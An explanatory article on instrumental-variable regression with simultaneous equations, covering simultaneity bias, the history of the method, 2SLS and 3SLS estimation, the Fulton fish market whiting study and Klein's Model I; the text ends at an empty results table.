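# Instrumental-variable regression under simultaneity: estimating effects and predicting under interventions

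## What goes wrong when two variables determine each other?

Instrumental-variable regression is a statistical method for estimating how strongly one variable responds to another when each affects the other. Economists developed it for markets, where the price affects how much people buy and the amount they buy affects the price. The same difficulty arises wherever an outcome affects its supposed cause, as household spending affects national income. The method relies on an outside source of variation, such as weather that damages a harvest without changing demand for the crop.

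The need for it comes from a failure of ordinary regression. Ordinary least squares (OLS), the usual form, draws a straight line through a cloud of data points and picks the slope that makes the squared misses add up to as little as possible. With an explanatory variable P and an outcome Q, that slope is

Cov(P,Q) / Var(P).

The variance Var(P) is the average squared deviation of P from its mean. The covariance Cov(P,Q) is the average product of the two variables' deviations from their means, and it is positive when they tend to be high together. The slope gives the best straight-line prediction of today's quantity from today's price alone. People go wrong when they read it as the change in quantity that would result from changing the price.

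### One market, two equations

Take the market for a single good over many days. Let Q be the quantity sold and P the price, each expressed as a deviation from its mean, so that P = 1 stands for a price one unit above average. Buyers behave according to the demand equation

Q = -P + U

and sellers according to the price equation

P = 0.5Q + V.

Buyers purchase one unit less for each one-unit increase in price. Sellers raise their asking price by half a unit for each extra unit they have to supply. The disturbances U and V (engineers would call them noise) represent everything in the equations that an analyst with only price and quantity records does not observe. U covers the other influences on demand, such as tastes and incomes, and has variance 2. V covers the other influences on the asking price, chiefly costs, and has variance 1. U and V are uncorrelated.

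An analyst who collects more data can observe part of each disturbance. U contains a taste shifter Z with variance 1, perhaps a holiday that makes people want the good. V contains a cost shifter W with variance 1/2, perhaps the price of a raw material. Z and W are uncorrelated with each other and with the rest of U and V.

Both equations are structural, meaning that each describes how one variable responds when others are changed, rather than how they happen to vary together. Their slopes, -1 and 0.5, are structural coefficients. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo tied the idea to a hypothetical experiment. In *Structural Models and Econometrics* (2015), a paper he read in 1954 and never published, a demand curve describes what happens when someone fixes a series of alternative prices, holds incomes and other prices constant, and records how much people buy. The experiment need never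 take place, but the equation has no definite meaning without it. A structural equation therefore keeps its meaning when rearranged, so demand can equally well be written as P = -Q + U. Abbring, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2025), in *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables*, note that variables may appear on either side of such an equation because it is not a regression. Regressing Q on P gives a different line from regressing P on Q, so rearranging one regression does not produce the other.

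On any given day both equations hold at once. To find the price and quantity that satisfy them, put the price equation into the demand equation:

Q = -(0.5Q + V) + U

1.5Q = U - V

Q = (U - V) / 1.5

Then put this quantity back into the price equation:

P = 0.5(U - V) / 1.5 + V = (0.5U + V) / 1.5

These two solutions are the reduced form of the system. Each jointly determined variable now depends only on things that come from outside.

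The divisor 1.5 comes from the feedback between price and quantity. If U rises by one unit, buyers would take one more unit at the old price. Sellers respond by raising the price by 0.5, which cuts purchases by 0.5, which lets the price fall back by 0.25, and so on. The quantity ends up higher by 1 - 0.5 + 0.25 - 0.125 + ..., which adds up to 2/3, matching the reduced form. A simultaneous model therefore need not assume that adjustment is instantaneous. Abbring and his co-authors note that one may treat a market equilibrium as the end point of a step-by-step price adjustment, provided the adjustment finishes before anyone records the data.

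Economists often call a variable endogenous if the model determines it and exogenous if it comes from outside the model. In that sense, P and Q are endogenous here, while Z and W are exogenous. In regression, an explanatory variable is endogenous if it is correlated with the disturbance of the equation in which it appears. Arellano (2014), in *Instrumental Variables in a Market Model*, warns that neither sense implies the other. The regression sense determines whether OLS recovers a structural coefficient.

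### The size of the bias

In this market the price is endogenous in both senses. On days when buyers are unusually keen, U is high, sales rise, and sellers raise the price. High prices are therefore more common on days of strong demand. A regression that compares high-price days with low-price days attributes part of the effect of buyers' keenness to the price.

The algebra takes two lines. Write the demand slope as b, so that Q = bP + U. Then Cov(P,Q) = b Var(P) + Cov(P,U), and dividing by Var(P) gives

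OLS slope = b + Cov(P,U) / Var(P).

The second term is the simultaneity bias. It vanishes only if the price is uncorrelated with the demand disturbance. The reduced form supplies both of its parts:

Cov(P,U) = 0.5 × 2 / 1.5 = 2/3

Var(P) = (0.25 × 2 + 1) / 2.25 = 2/3

The bias is +1 and the structural coefficient is -1, so OLS estimates a demand slope of 0. An analyst would conclude that buyers do not respond to price, when in fact each one-unit increase in price reduces the quantity demanded by one unit. Regressing price on quantity gives a bias of Cov(Q,V)/Var(Q) = -0.5, which cancels the sellers' coefficient of 0.5. Both estimated slopes are 0 because price and quantity are uncorrelated in these data, even though each affects the other.

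The zero is a result of the chosen numbers, and other numbers would produce other errors. If c is the slope of the price equation, the OLS slope works out as

(b Var(V) + c Var(U)) / (Var(V) + c² Var(U)).

This is a weighted average of b, the slope of the demand curve, and 1/c, the slope of the sellers' curve with quantity on the left (here 2). The weights depend on which side of the market shifts more. If the variance of V rises from 1 to 10, so that costs vary much more than demand, OLS gives about -0.86, close to the true demand slope. If the variance falls to 0.1, OLS gives +1.5, much closer to the sellers' slope than to the demand slope. In Arellano's fish-market example, demand does not depend on price at all, but the fitted slope is again positive, as if buyers wanted more fish when fish was expensive.

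More data do not help, because a larger sample brings the sample covariance and variance closer to their true values, whose ratio is 0. With normally distributed (bell-curve) disturbances, the standard error of the slope in this market, the usual measure of its sampling uncertainty, is about 0.1 after 200 days and 0.01 after 20,000, so the analyst becomes more certain of a wrong estimate. Statisticians call such an estimator inconsistent. *Consistency and Simultaneous-Equation Bias*, a set of lecture notes, derives the same result for household consumption and national income. Consumption is part of income, so an unexplained burst of spending raises both, and OLS misestimates how much people spend out of an extra pound. Inspecting the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted values, does not reveal the error either, because OLS makes them uncorrelated with the price by construction,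 even when the true disturbance is correlated with it.

A more sophisticated calculation on the same two columns of data would not help the analyst either. With normal disturbances, three numbers summarize all the information in those columns: Var(P) = 2/3, Var(Q) = 4/3 and a covariance of 0. But the market has four unknowns, two slopes and two disturbance variances. A market with slopes of -2 and 1, and disturbance variances of 4 and 2, would generate the same three numbers. So would a market in which price and quantity did not affect each other. Economists call this the identification problem, and only information from outside the two columns can solve it.

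The same algebra applies outside markets. Let Q be the temperature of a machine and P the flow of coolant. Each unit of coolant lowers the temperature by one degree, and a controller increases the flow by half a unit for every degree the temperature rises. U is random heating, and V is everything else that moves the valve. The equations are the same as before, and a regression of temperature on coolant has a slope of zero. An engineer who relied on that slope might wrongly conclude that coolant has no effect and remove the cooling system.

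### Other sources of the same symptom

An explanatory variable can be correlated with the disturbance even without feedback. Chalak and Hall, in *Endogeneity and Simultaneity*, list omitted variables and measurement error alongside simultaneity as the leading causes in linear models. The same formula, Cov(P,U)/Var(P), gives the bias in all three cases, which makes them easy to confuse.

An omitted common cause moves both variables from outside. In an example from Haavelmo's 1954 paper, newspapers report a threat of war, sellers adjust their prices to the news, and buyers then react partly to the price and partly to the news. Quantity doesn't affect price, but price is still correlated with the demand disturbance. Suppose the sellers in the running example ignored quantity, so that P = V, and a single event of variance 1 accounted for all of V and half the variance of U. The bias would again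 be +1 and the OLS slope again 0, but an extra unit of demand would raise sales by a full unit, compared with two thirds of a unit in the market with feedback.

Measurement error in the explanatory variable has a more predictable effect than simultaneity. If clerks record the price with random mistakes, the recorded price varies more than the true one, but buyers don't respond to the mistakes, so the fitted slope shrinks towards zero. For example, if the true price has variance 1 and is unrelated to U, and the mistakes also have variance 1, a slope of -1 would appear as -0.5. Random mistakes of this kind cannot reverse the sign of the slope in a regression with one explanatory variable, whereas simultaneity can make an estimated demand curve slope upward.

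Errors in recording the outcome do less harm, and Arellano uses them to show that mutual determination does not always cause bias. Suppose demand has no real disturbance and the only noise in the demand equation comes from miscounted sales. Buyers and sellers still determine price and quantity together. But sellers respond to actual sales, not to counting errors, so if those errors are also unrelated to costs, price is uncorrelated with the noise and OLS estimates the demand slope correctly. The bias arises when the other side of the system reacts to the disturbance.

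### How economists found the problem

A puzzle about pig iron brought this problem to light. In 1914 the American economist Henry Moore published statistical "laws of demand" for various goods. His curves for crops sloped downwards as usual, but his curve for pig iron sloped upwards, meaning that the price was higher when more iron came to market. Moore took this for a new type of demand curve. He argued that his curves described the changes society was actually undergoing, and were therefore better for prediction than textbook curves, which hold everything else constant.

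The economist Philip Wright offered a simpler explanation in a 1915 review, which Abbring et al. discuss. Moore had traced economic fluctuations to rainfall. Rain shifts the supply of crops, so crop prices and quantities move along a fairly steady demand curve. Good harvests also stimulate business, which shifts the demand for iron, so iron prices and quantities move along the supply curve. Moore had probably estimated a supply curve and called it a demand curve. Wright added that if ironmasters relied on Moore's law and quadrupled their output in the hope of higher prices, his prediction would fail. A slope that correctly describes past data can be useless for predicting what happens when someone changes the process that generated the data.

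The review had little influence. According to *Who Invented Instrumental Variable Regression?* (Stock and Trebbi, 2003), Wright's treatment filled less than a page, and the other early work overlooked an explanation that Marcel Lenoir had published in French in 1913. The influential statement was *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* (Working, 1927). Working argued that whether a fitted curve approximates demand or supply depends on which of the two varies more, which is what the weighted average derived above shows.

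Wright returned to the subject in 1928, in an appendix to a book on tariffs that a journal has since reprinted as *Effects of a duty on price and output* (2025). He wanted to know how buyers and producers of butter and flaxseed would respond to an import duty, and explained why he could not work this out from records of price and output alone: "The unknown quantities are too numerous for the equations." His solution was to use additional factors that shift one curve but not the other, which is the idea behind the modern instrument. For butter, he estimated the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in quantity for a one per cent change in price, at -0.62 and the elasticity of supply at 1.43. For flaxseed, his estimates were -0.80 and 2.39. He warned against relying on the exact values because his data included the war years, but thought they showed clearly that supply was elastic and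 demand was not.

Some historians credited the appendix to Philip's son Sewall, a geneticist whose path-diagram method it uses. Stock and Trebbi compared how often the two men used small words and certain grammatical constructions, and concluded that Philip wrote it. Economists ignored the solution for years, and others rediscovered it in the 1940s.

By then Haavelmo had restated the problem for whole systems of equations. In *The Statistical Implications of a System of Simultaneous Equations* (1943), he observed that if economic relations were exact, a demand curve and a supply curve might yield a single point of intersection, from which nobody could infer the slope of either. Real relations contain random elements, which scatter the points and make the problem statistical. Haavelmo showed that these random elements must enter the analysis jointly. A regression estimates the average of one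 variable for a given value of another. When several equations hold at once, that average generally does not follow the structural equation linking the two variables. Fitting the equations one at a time by OLS therefore gives the wrong coefficients, however well each line fits. Also in 1943, the Cowles Commission, a research institute then in Chicago, began a programme built on his approach, and over that decade the terms "structural form" and "reduced form" came into common use.

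## How does an instrument remove the bias?

In the running example of a market, the cost shifter W (the price of a raw material) can serve as the kind of additional factor that Philip Wright used. When W rises by one unit, sellers ask one unit more for any given quantity. Buyers respond to the price of the good, not the price of the raw material, so the demand curve does not shift and the market moves along it. By the reduced form, the price rises by 1/1.5, or 2/3, and the quantity falls by 2/3. The quantity therefore falls by one unit for each unit the price rises, which is the slope of the demand curve.

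An analyst can therefore compare days when the raw material is expensive with days when it is cheap. The product's price differs between these two groups, but buyers are on average equally keen in both. OLS instead compares all high-price days with all low-price days.

### Three conditions and a ratio

Economists call W an instrument for the price. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning*, list three conditions that an instrument must meet. For W in the demand equation, they are:

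- Relevance: W is correlated with the price, so Cov(W,P) is not zero.
- Exclusion: W affects the quantity demanded only through the price, so it does not appear in the demand equation.
- Independence: W is unrelated to the demand disturbance U. In a linear equation it is enough that Cov(W,U) is zero.

To see why each is needed, suppose that W might also affect demand directly, with coefficient d:

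Q = bP + dW + U

Taking the covariance of both sides with W gives

Cov(W,Q) = b Cov(W,P) + d Var(W) + Cov(W,U).

Exclusion makes d zero, which removes the second term on the right. Independence removes the third. Relevance then permits division by Cov(W,P):

b = Cov(W,Q) / Cov(W,P).

This is the instrumental-variable ratio. The covariance between the price and the demand disturbance, which biased OLS, does not appear in it. In the running market W has variance 1/2, so the reduced form gives

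Cov(W,Q) = -0.5 / 1.5 = -1/3

Cov(W,P) = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

and the ratio is -1, the true demand slope. It has to be a ratio of covariances. Wu and colleagues print it with correlations in an introductory example, but that version equals the slope only if price and quantity have the same variance. Here it would give -0.71.

If W did not affect the price, both covariances would be zero and the ratio would be 0/0. In a sample, the ratio would be one random number divided by another. If a more expensive raw material also made buyers want half a unit more at any given price, perhaps because they feared a shortage, the ratio would be -0.4. It would also be -0.4 if W had no direct effect on demand but had a covariance of 0.25 with U.

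An analyst can check relevance by regressing the price on W. Wu and colleagues describe exclusion and independence as untestable in practice. U is unobserved, and its obvious substitute, the residual Q - bP calculated with the estimated b, is uncorrelated with W by construction, whether or not the conditions hold. The analyst therefore has to justify the instrument from knowledge of the market.

### Which slope does the instrument identify?

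The taste shifter Z does for the sellers' equation what W does for the buyers'. A holiday makes people want more of the good but does not change what sellers ask for a given quantity. Z has variance 1, so Cov(Z,P) = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 and Cov(Z,Q) = 1/1.5 = 2/3. In the price equation, quantity is the explanatory variable, so the ratio is

Cov(Z,P) / Cov(Z,Q) = 0.5,

the true slope.

Z can't be used to estimate demand, because it is part of U. The ratio Cov(Z,Q)/Cov(Z,P) equals 2, which is again the slope of the supply curve, with quantity on the left. A variable that shifts one equation identifies the other. In Arellano's formal statement, whether demand is identified depends on whether something observable shifts supply.

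The ratio also follows from a moment condition, a statement about averages. At the true b, Q - bP equals U, so W(Q - bP) averages zero. The instrumental-variable estimate is the value of b that makes this average zero in the sample. OLS chooses b to make the sample average of P(Q - bP) zero instead, but in this market that product averages 2/3 at the true b.

According to Chalak and Hall, Olav Reiersøl derived the estimator this way in 1941 while working on measurement error. He multiplied the equation by the instruments, dropped the unobservable product of instruments and disturbance, and solved what was left. The name "instrumental variables" comes from his 1945 thesis, though he credited the economist Ragnar Frisch with coining it.

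### Counting instruments

Estimation requires at least one moment equation for each unknown coefficient, and each instrument supplies one. Explanatory variables that are uncorrelated with the disturbance can serve as their own instruments, as Bruce Hansen's textbook chapter *Instrumental Variables* points out, so only the endogenous ones need instruments from outside the equation. The order condition, which Tjalling Koopmans of the Cowles Commission stated in 1949, therefore requires an equation to leave out at least as many of the system's exogenous variables as it has endogenous explanatory variables. Economists call the equation just-identified if the two numbers match and over-identified if it leaves out more.

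Suppose the analyst of the running market has records of W but not of Z. Demand has one endogenous explanatory variable, the price, and leaves out W, so it passes. The sellers' equation fails. It reads

P = cQ + gW + (the rest of V)

and has one endogenous explanatory variable, the quantity, but it leaves out no recorded exogenous variable. The one available moment equation is Cov(W,P) = c Cov(W,Q) + g Var(W), or

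1/3 = -c/3 + g/2.

The true values c = 0.5 and g = 1 satisfy it, but so do c = 0 with g = 2/3 and c = 2 with g = 2. No amount of data will narrow down the pairs of values that satisfy it.

The order condition only counts variables, so an equation can pass it and still not be identified. If the analyst added a daily coin toss to the records, the sellers' equation would pass because it leaves out one exogenous variable, but coin tosses do not affect the quantity. The rank condition also requires that the excluded variables move the endogenous explanatory variables and, if there are several, that they move them in different proportions. For example, a demand equation might contain the prices of two kinds of fish, with wind and wave height as instruments. If both instruments always raised the two prices in the same proportion, the analyst could not separate the effects of the two prices. Chalak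 and Hall report that Koopmans showed the rank condition to be necessary and sufficient for identification through excluded variables, while the order condition is only necessary.

Arellano points out another way to identify the sellers' equation. Once W has identified demand, the analyst can calculate U = Q - bP for every day. If U is uncorrelated with the sellers' disturbance, it is a demand shifter and can serve as the instrument. In the running example, Cov(U,P)/Cov(U,Q) is indeed 0.5. But this requires that nothing unobserved moves both sides of the market, an assumption that is usually harder to defend than a particular instrument.

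### Two-stage least squares

An over-identified equation has more moment equations than unknowns. With two cost shifters, each gives its own ratio, and in any finite sample the two ratios will differ. Two-stage least squares (2SLS) combines them:

1. First stage: regress the price on all the instruments by OLS.
2. Use that regression to calculate a fitted price P̂ for each day.
3. Second stage: regress the quantity on P̂ by OLS. The slope is the 2SLS estimate.

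If the demand equation contains exogenous explanatory variables, such as the day of the week, they belong in both regressions.

With W as the only instrument in the running market, the first-stage slope is Cov(W,P)/Var(W) = 2/3, so P̂ = (2/3)W. This fitted price has variance 2/9, a third of the actual price's variance. Its covariance with quantity is (2/3) × (-1/3) = -2/9. The second-stage slope is therefore -1, the same as the ratio. The fitted price contains only the price movements that come from costs, and those are unrelated to buyers' keenness.

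In matrix form, let the column y hold n observations of the outcome, let X hold the k explanatory variables, and let A hold the m instruments, including any exogenous explanatory variables. The structural equation is y = Xβ + u. Define

H = A(A'A)⁻¹A'.

Multiplying a column of data by H projects it onto the instruments, which means replacing it with the closest linear combination of the columns of A. The first-stage fitted values are X̂ = HX, and the second stage gives

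β̂ = (X̂'X̂)⁻¹X̂'y = (X'HX)⁻¹X'Hy.

The two expressions agree because projecting twice gives the same result as projecting once. For the same reason, β̂ solves the moment condition X̂'(y - Xβ) = 0, in which the fitted values act as the instruments. The first stage has therefore combined the m instruments into the k needed to estimate β. When m = k, the formula simplifies to (A'X)⁻¹A'y, which is the matrix version of the ratio and the estimator Reiersøl proposed.

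The method above estimates one equation at a time. Three-stage least squares starts with the same first stage but estimates the equations of a system jointly.

### Standard errors

Running the two regressions by hand gives the right slope but the wrong standard error. OLS software estimates the noise from the residuals of the second regression, Q - b̂P̂, which use the fitted price. But the disturbance in the demand equation is Q - bP, because buyers respond to the actual price.

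In the running market, the demand disturbance has variance 2, but the second-stage residual has variance 10/9, so after 200 days the software would report a standard error of about 0.16 when the correct figure is 0.21. The reported standard error is too small here because the slope is negative and the price is positively correlated with the disturbance. It would be too large if, for example, consumption depended positively on income and unexplained spending raised income.

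The remedy is to keep the 2SLS slope, recalculate the residuals with the actual explanatory variables, and estimate the variance of the disturbance, σ², from those. The estimated covariance matrix of the coefficients is then

σ̂²(X'HX)⁻¹.

Dedicated 2SLS commands do this automatically. The formula assumes that the disturbance has the same variance every day and is uncorrelated from one day to the next. When either assumption is doubtful, analysts use a robust version that computes the variance from the individual squared residuals, or from groups of neighbouring days.

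After 200 days, even the correct standard error is about twice the OLS standard error of 0.1. 2SLS uses only the third of the price variation that comes from W. The 2SLS line also fits the data worse. With a slope of -1, the residuals have a variance of 2, while quantity itself has a variance of 4/3, so the true demand curve predicts daily sales worse than guessing the average. A low or even negative R² (the share of variance explained) is therefore no evidence against a 2SLS estimate of a structural coefficient.

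### Consistent, but not unbiased

2SLS is consistent, which means that it converges on the true coefficient as the sample grows. It is not unbiased in finite samples. With one instrument, the estimation error is

b̂ - b = (sample covariance of W and U) / (sample covariance of W and P).

W and U are uncorrelated in the population, but in any sample they will be slightly correlated by chance. Because the price depends on U, this chance correlation also changes the denominator of the estimate. Suppose everything else is at its population value. If the sample covariance of W and U is 0.05, the estimate is -0.86, and if it is -0.05, the estimate is -1.16. The two cases are equally likely, but their errors do not cancel. With a hundred times as many days, chance covariances are typically a tenth as large, and the asymmetry almost disappears.

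With a single instrument and normal disturbances, the estimator has no mean, because the denominator comes close to zero often enough for huge errors to dominate the average. Most estimates still lie near the true value when the instrument is strong. Adding instruments biases 2SLS towards OLS, because the first stage can then fit more of the chance movements in the price, including those caused by U. With as many instruments as observations, the first stage fits perfectly, so P̂ equals P and 2SLS is the same as OLS.

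### Storms and the price of whiting

The Fulton fish market in New York is the standard real example. *Testing for Imperfect Competition at the Fulton Fish Market* (Graddy, 1995) uses the inventory sheets of one of the six dealers who sold significant quantities of whiting. The sheets record 2,868 transactions between 2 December 1991 and 8 May 1992. Graddy also spent 19 days at the market recording sales by hand, and her notes closely matched the sheets.

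Grouping the transactions by day gives 111 observations. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, reports that the dealer sold an average of 6,335 pounds a day at 88 cents a pound. Prices moved a great deal, with the daily average rising from 33 cents on Friday 1 May to $1.75 a week later.

The instrument is stormy weather at sea. In *The Fulton Fish Market*, Graddy (2006) counts a day as stormy if, over the three days before trading, waves averaged more than 4.5 feet and wind averaged more than 18 knots. Her weather data came from the boating forecast in the New York Times. By this definition, 29% of the days were stormy.

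Relevance is plausible because wind and waves make fish harder to catch, and the data support this. The argument for exclusion is that a restaurant owner buying whiting has no reason to care how high the waves were two days earlier. Bad weather on land might keep customers at home, so some of the regressions control for it. Graddy also found no apparent link between storms and the quality of the whiting. An objection that is harder to answer is that storms also make other fish scarce, which could lead buyers to switch to whiting and make the estimated response too small.

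The regressions use logarithms, so the slope is an elasticity. OLS gives -0.54 with a standard error of 0.18: a 1% higher price goes with about 0.5% lower sales. For the instrumental estimate, Imbens first regresses each variable on the storm indicator. On stormy days the log quantity is lower by 0.36 (standard error 0.15) and the log price is higher by 0.34 (0.07). In ordinary terms, sales are about 30% lower and prices about 40% higher. Dividing the unrounded figures gives

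-0.36 / 0.34 = -1.08,

with a standard error of 0.46. Graddy reports the same estimate with a standard error of 0.48. With controls for the day of the week and the weather on shore, she gets -1.22 (0.55), while the OLS estimate stays at -0.54.

The OLS estimate is closer to zero, as expected if the dealer's prices rise on days of strong demand. An elasticity near -1 means that a storm barely changes the dealer's revenue, since the higher price makes up for the smaller quantity. But the estimate is imprecise, with a conventional 95% interval around -1.08 that runs from about -2.0 to -0.2 and includes the OLS figure.

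Graddy and Kennedy (2006), in *When are Supply and Demand Determined Recursively Rather than Simultaneously?*, found that price affects the quantity sold in this market through the dealer's inventories. Whiting keeps for up to four days, so the dealer can hold some back when the price is low and sell yesterday's leftovers when it is high. Fishermen catch the fish before the market opens, so today's price can't affect the catch. If the dealer sold whatever arrived each day, quantity would affect price but not the reverse.

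To test this, they ran OLS on only the 34 days on which inventories hardly changed and got an elasticity of -0.96 (0.45). The instrumental estimates for the full sample were close to this, at -1.22 with storms as the instrument and -0.95 (0.41) with a second indicator for moderately bad weather added. This supports their explanation, but less strongly than they conclude. With 34 days the standard error is large, and their regression has quantity on the left and price on the right. If the quantity really is settled before trading starts, demand disturbances still move the price, so the unbiased regression has price on the left, as in their own theoretical model. The regression they ran would then understate the elasticity.

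They also applied a Hausman test, which tests whether the OLS and instrumental estimates differ by more than chance would explain. For the full sample, the p-value was 0.15 with storms alone and 0.27 with both weather indicators. For the 77 days with larger inventory changes, it was 0.03 with storms alone. Because these results are mixed, the case for preferring the instrumental estimate rests more on how the market works than on the test.

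Graddy's original study estimated demand with price as the dependent variable. It did so separately for two groups of buyers, because she found that Asian buyers paid about 7% less than white buyers for fish of the same quality. Using 2SLS with four weather measurements and the days of the week, she found that a 1% larger quantity lowered the price by 0.76% for Asian buyers and 0.97% for white buyers. Inverting these figures gives elasticities of roughly -1.3 and -1.0. These agree with the later estimates, but both sets of estimates come from the same dealer and largely the same storms.

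All these regressions also assume that the elasticity is the same every day. *The Interpretation of Instrumental Variables Estimators in Simultaneous Equations Models* (Angrist, Graddy and Imbens, 2000) studies what the ratio measures without that assumption. *Supply and Demand with Market Heterogeneity* (Gaarder, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds for this market that put demand outside the range of the linear estimate, with a stronger response to price.

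The storms appear in the supply equation, so they do not identify supply. The day of the week may shift demand, since buyers purchase more on Mondays, Thursdays and Fridays, but it probably shifts supply too. Deliveries follow the same weekly pattern, averaging 7,980 pounds on Fridays and 4,443 on Tuesdays.

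## What does three-stage least squares add?

2SLS estimates one equation at a time, so an analyst with records of the raw-material price W can estimate demand in the running market example without specifying the sellers' equation. But events that disturb buyers on a given day often disturb sellers as well, so the errors in the two equations can be correlated. Three-stage least squares (3SLS) uses this correlation by estimating all the equations together.

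Zellner and Theil developed the method in *Three-Stage Least Squares* (1962), when few economists could estimate whole systems of equations. The Cowles Commission had worked out the theory, but according to Pollock, in *The Classical Econometric Model*, economists found it hard to absorb and the computers of the day were inadequate. Zellner and Theil called their method very simple to compute, "apart from the inversion of one big matrix". 2SLS and 3SLS then became the main methods in most empirical work with such models.

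### The three stages

Write equation i of a system as y_i = X_iβ_i + u_i, with n observations, and let A again hold all the instruments. The method goes as follows:

1. Regress the explanatory variables of every equation on A, and keep the fitted values X̂_i = HX_i.
2. Estimate each equation by 2SLS. Calculate the residuals û_i with the actual explanatory variables, and use them to estimate the variances and covariances of the disturbances: σ̂_ij = û_i'û_j / n. Together these form the matrix Σ̂.
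3. Stack the equations on top of one another as y = Xβ + u, and estimate all the coefficients at once by generalized least squares.

OLS gives every miss the same weight. Generalized least squares gives less weight to equations with noisy disturbances and allows for disturbances that tend to occur together. The 3SLS formula is

β̂ = [X̂'(Σ̂⁻¹ ⊗ I)X̂]⁻¹ X̂'(Σ̂⁻¹ ⊗ I)y.

X̂ has each equation's fitted values in a separate block and zeros elsewhere, so the price in the demand equation gets its own coefficient. Using fitted values removes the simultaneity bias, as in 2SLS. Σ̂⁻¹ supplies the weights, and ⊗ with the identity matrix I applies the same weights to every day, which assumes that disturbances are uncorrelated across days. The bracketed inverse at the front is also the estimated covariance matrix of the coefficients. Replacing Σ̂ with the identity matrix gives 2SLS for each equation.

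### Where the extra precision comes from

Change the running market in one respect. Rumours of a shortage now make buyers keener and sellers dearer on the same days. Write the sellers' equation as

P = 0.5Q + W + R,

where R is the part of V that W does not account for. R has variance 0.5, and because of the rumours it also has a covariance of 0.5 with the demand disturbance U. W is still unrelated to both, so 2SLS still estimates the demand slope consistently.

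Suppose the analyst knows the sellers' pricing rule exactly. This is the extreme case of an over-identified equation, since nothing in it remains to be estimated, and it lets the analyst calculate R for every day. In the population W and R are uncorrelated, but in a given sample they might have a covariance of 0.05 by chance. Each unit of R comes with one unit of U on average, so the best guess is that W also has a chance covariance of 0.05 with U. The analyst cannot observe that covariance, and one of that size was enough to move the instrumental estimate from -1 to -0.86 in the earlier calculation. 3SLS subtracts the estimated part:

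b̂ = Cov(W, Q - R) / Cov(W, P).

The remaining noise, U - R, has variance 2 + 0.5 - 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, compared with 2 for U alone. After 200 days, the standard error of the demand slope is 0.18 with 3SLS and 0.21 with 2SLS.

More generally, if the disturbances of two equations have correlation ρ, adding the second equation can reduce the variance of the first equation's estimates by at most a fraction ρ². Here ρ is 0.5 and the reduction is 25%. If ρ were 0.2, the reduction would be at most 4%.

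The gain is smaller if the analyst also has to estimate the sellers' equation, and it disappears if that equation is just-identified. In that case, estimation makes the equation's residuals exactly uncorrelated with every instrument, so they can't be used to detect any chance covariance between the instruments and the equation's disturbance. This is why Zellner and Theil require, for a gain in any equation, that its disturbance be correlated with those of other equations and that some of those other equations be over-identified.

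If every equation is just-identified, 3SLS and 2SLS give identical estimates however strongly the disturbances are correlated. That would happen in the running market example if the analyst recorded both W and Z, since demand leaves out only W and the sellers' equation leaves out only Z. The two methods also coincide if the covariances in Σ̂ are all zero, because the weights then cancel within each equation. In practice the estimated covariances are never exactly zero, so when the true disturbances are uncorrelated, 3SLS differs slightly from 2SLS only because of sampling error.

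Estimating just-identified equations jointly with over-identified ones can make the just-identified estimates more precise. Narayanan (1969), in *Computation of Zellner-Theil's Three Stage Least Squares Estimates*, points out that leaving the just-identified equations out of the joint estimation does not reduce the large-sample precision of the over-identified estimates.

Leenders and Rothenberg (1964), in *Efficient Estimation of Simultaneous Equation Systems*, compared 3SLS with full-information maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients of the whole system that make the observed data most probable. Under a condition on the covariance matrix of the disturbances, both are efficient in large samples, meaning that no other method can be more precise. Brundy and Jorgenson (1974), in *The Relative Efficiency of Instrumental Variables Estimators of Systems of Simultaneous Equations*,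 state the result for normal disturbances and an unrestricted covariance matrix.

Apart from precision, a reason to estimate equations jointly is that economic theory sometimes implies that a coefficient in one equation equals a coefficient in another, as in models of demand for several goods. Henningsen and Hamann note in *systemfit* that imposing or testing such a restriction requires joint estimation. The paper describes a package for the statistical language R that estimates systems by OLS, 2SLS, 3SLS and some related methods.

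### One wrong equation can bias the others

The correction that improves the demand estimate relies on the sellers' equation being right. In a two-equation system, 3SLS chooses the demand coefficients so that the fitted explanatory variables are uncorrelated with

û₁ - (σ̂₁₂/σ̂₂₂)û₂,

where equation 1 is demand and equation 2 is the sellers' equation. If the second equation is wrong, û₂ may be correlated with the instruments even in an infinite sample, and the error passes into the demand slope.

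Suppose that sellers in the market with rumours actually raise their price by 1.2 units, and not 1, when the raw material becomes one unit dearer. The analyst's residual for the sellers' equation is now R + 0.2W. Its variance is 0.52 and its covariance with W is 0.1, which 3SLS treats as a matter of chance and corrects for. Cov(W,Q) is -0.4 and Cov(W,P) is 0.4, so the estimated demand slope converges on

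(-0.4 - (0.5/0.52) × 0.1) / 0.4 = -1.24.

2SLS still gives -1 because it doesn't use the sellers' equation, and the demand equation and its instrument are correct. A mistake in a just-identified equation would not affect the other equations' estimates, since its residuals are uncorrelated with the instruments by construction. Only overidentified equations can improve the other estimates, and a mistake in one of them can also distort those estimates.

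Standard 3SLS also has a stricter requirement for instruments than 2SLS. Every instrument must be unrelated to every disturbance in the system, not only to the disturbance of the equation in which it is used. An analyst who doubts that this holds can use a separate list of instruments for each equation, but Henningsen and Hamann, following Peter Schmidt, warn that the usual 3SLS formula can then be inconsistent. Two of the alternative versions they list remain consistent.

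A Hausman test compares the 2SLS and 3SLS estimates. If all the instruments are valid throughout the system, the two should differ only by sampling error, so a larger difference suggests that 3SLS is inconsistent. The test assumes that 2SLS is consistent, and a rejection does not identify which equation causes the problem.

### Klein's Model I

The usual test case is the economist Lawrence Klein's small model of the US economy between the wars. Renfro (2009), in *Building and Using a Small Macroeconometric Model*, dates most of the work on it to 1944–47, when calculating the coefficients of one regression took about a day. Klein published the model in 1950, and textbooks have used it ever since because it is complete but fits on a few pages.

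The model has three equations to estimate. Consumption depends on profits this year and last year and on total wages. Investment depends on profits this year and last year and on the capital stock at the start of the year. Private wages depend on private output this year and last year and on a time trend. Accounting identities complete the model. For example, output is the sum of consumption, investment and government spending, and profits are output minus taxes and private wages. Profits therefore affect spending and also depend on it.

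The eight instruments are the constant, government spending, taxes, government wages, the trend, and last year's profits, capital and output. Each equation has four coefficients, so all three equations are over-identified. The estimates below come from NYU Stern's *Chapter 16. Simultaneous Equations Models*, which provides the computer output for a textbook by William Greene. They use 21 annual observations, from 1921 to 1941. Standard errors are in brackets.

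| Equation and variable | OLS | 2SLS | 3SLS |
|---|---|---|---|
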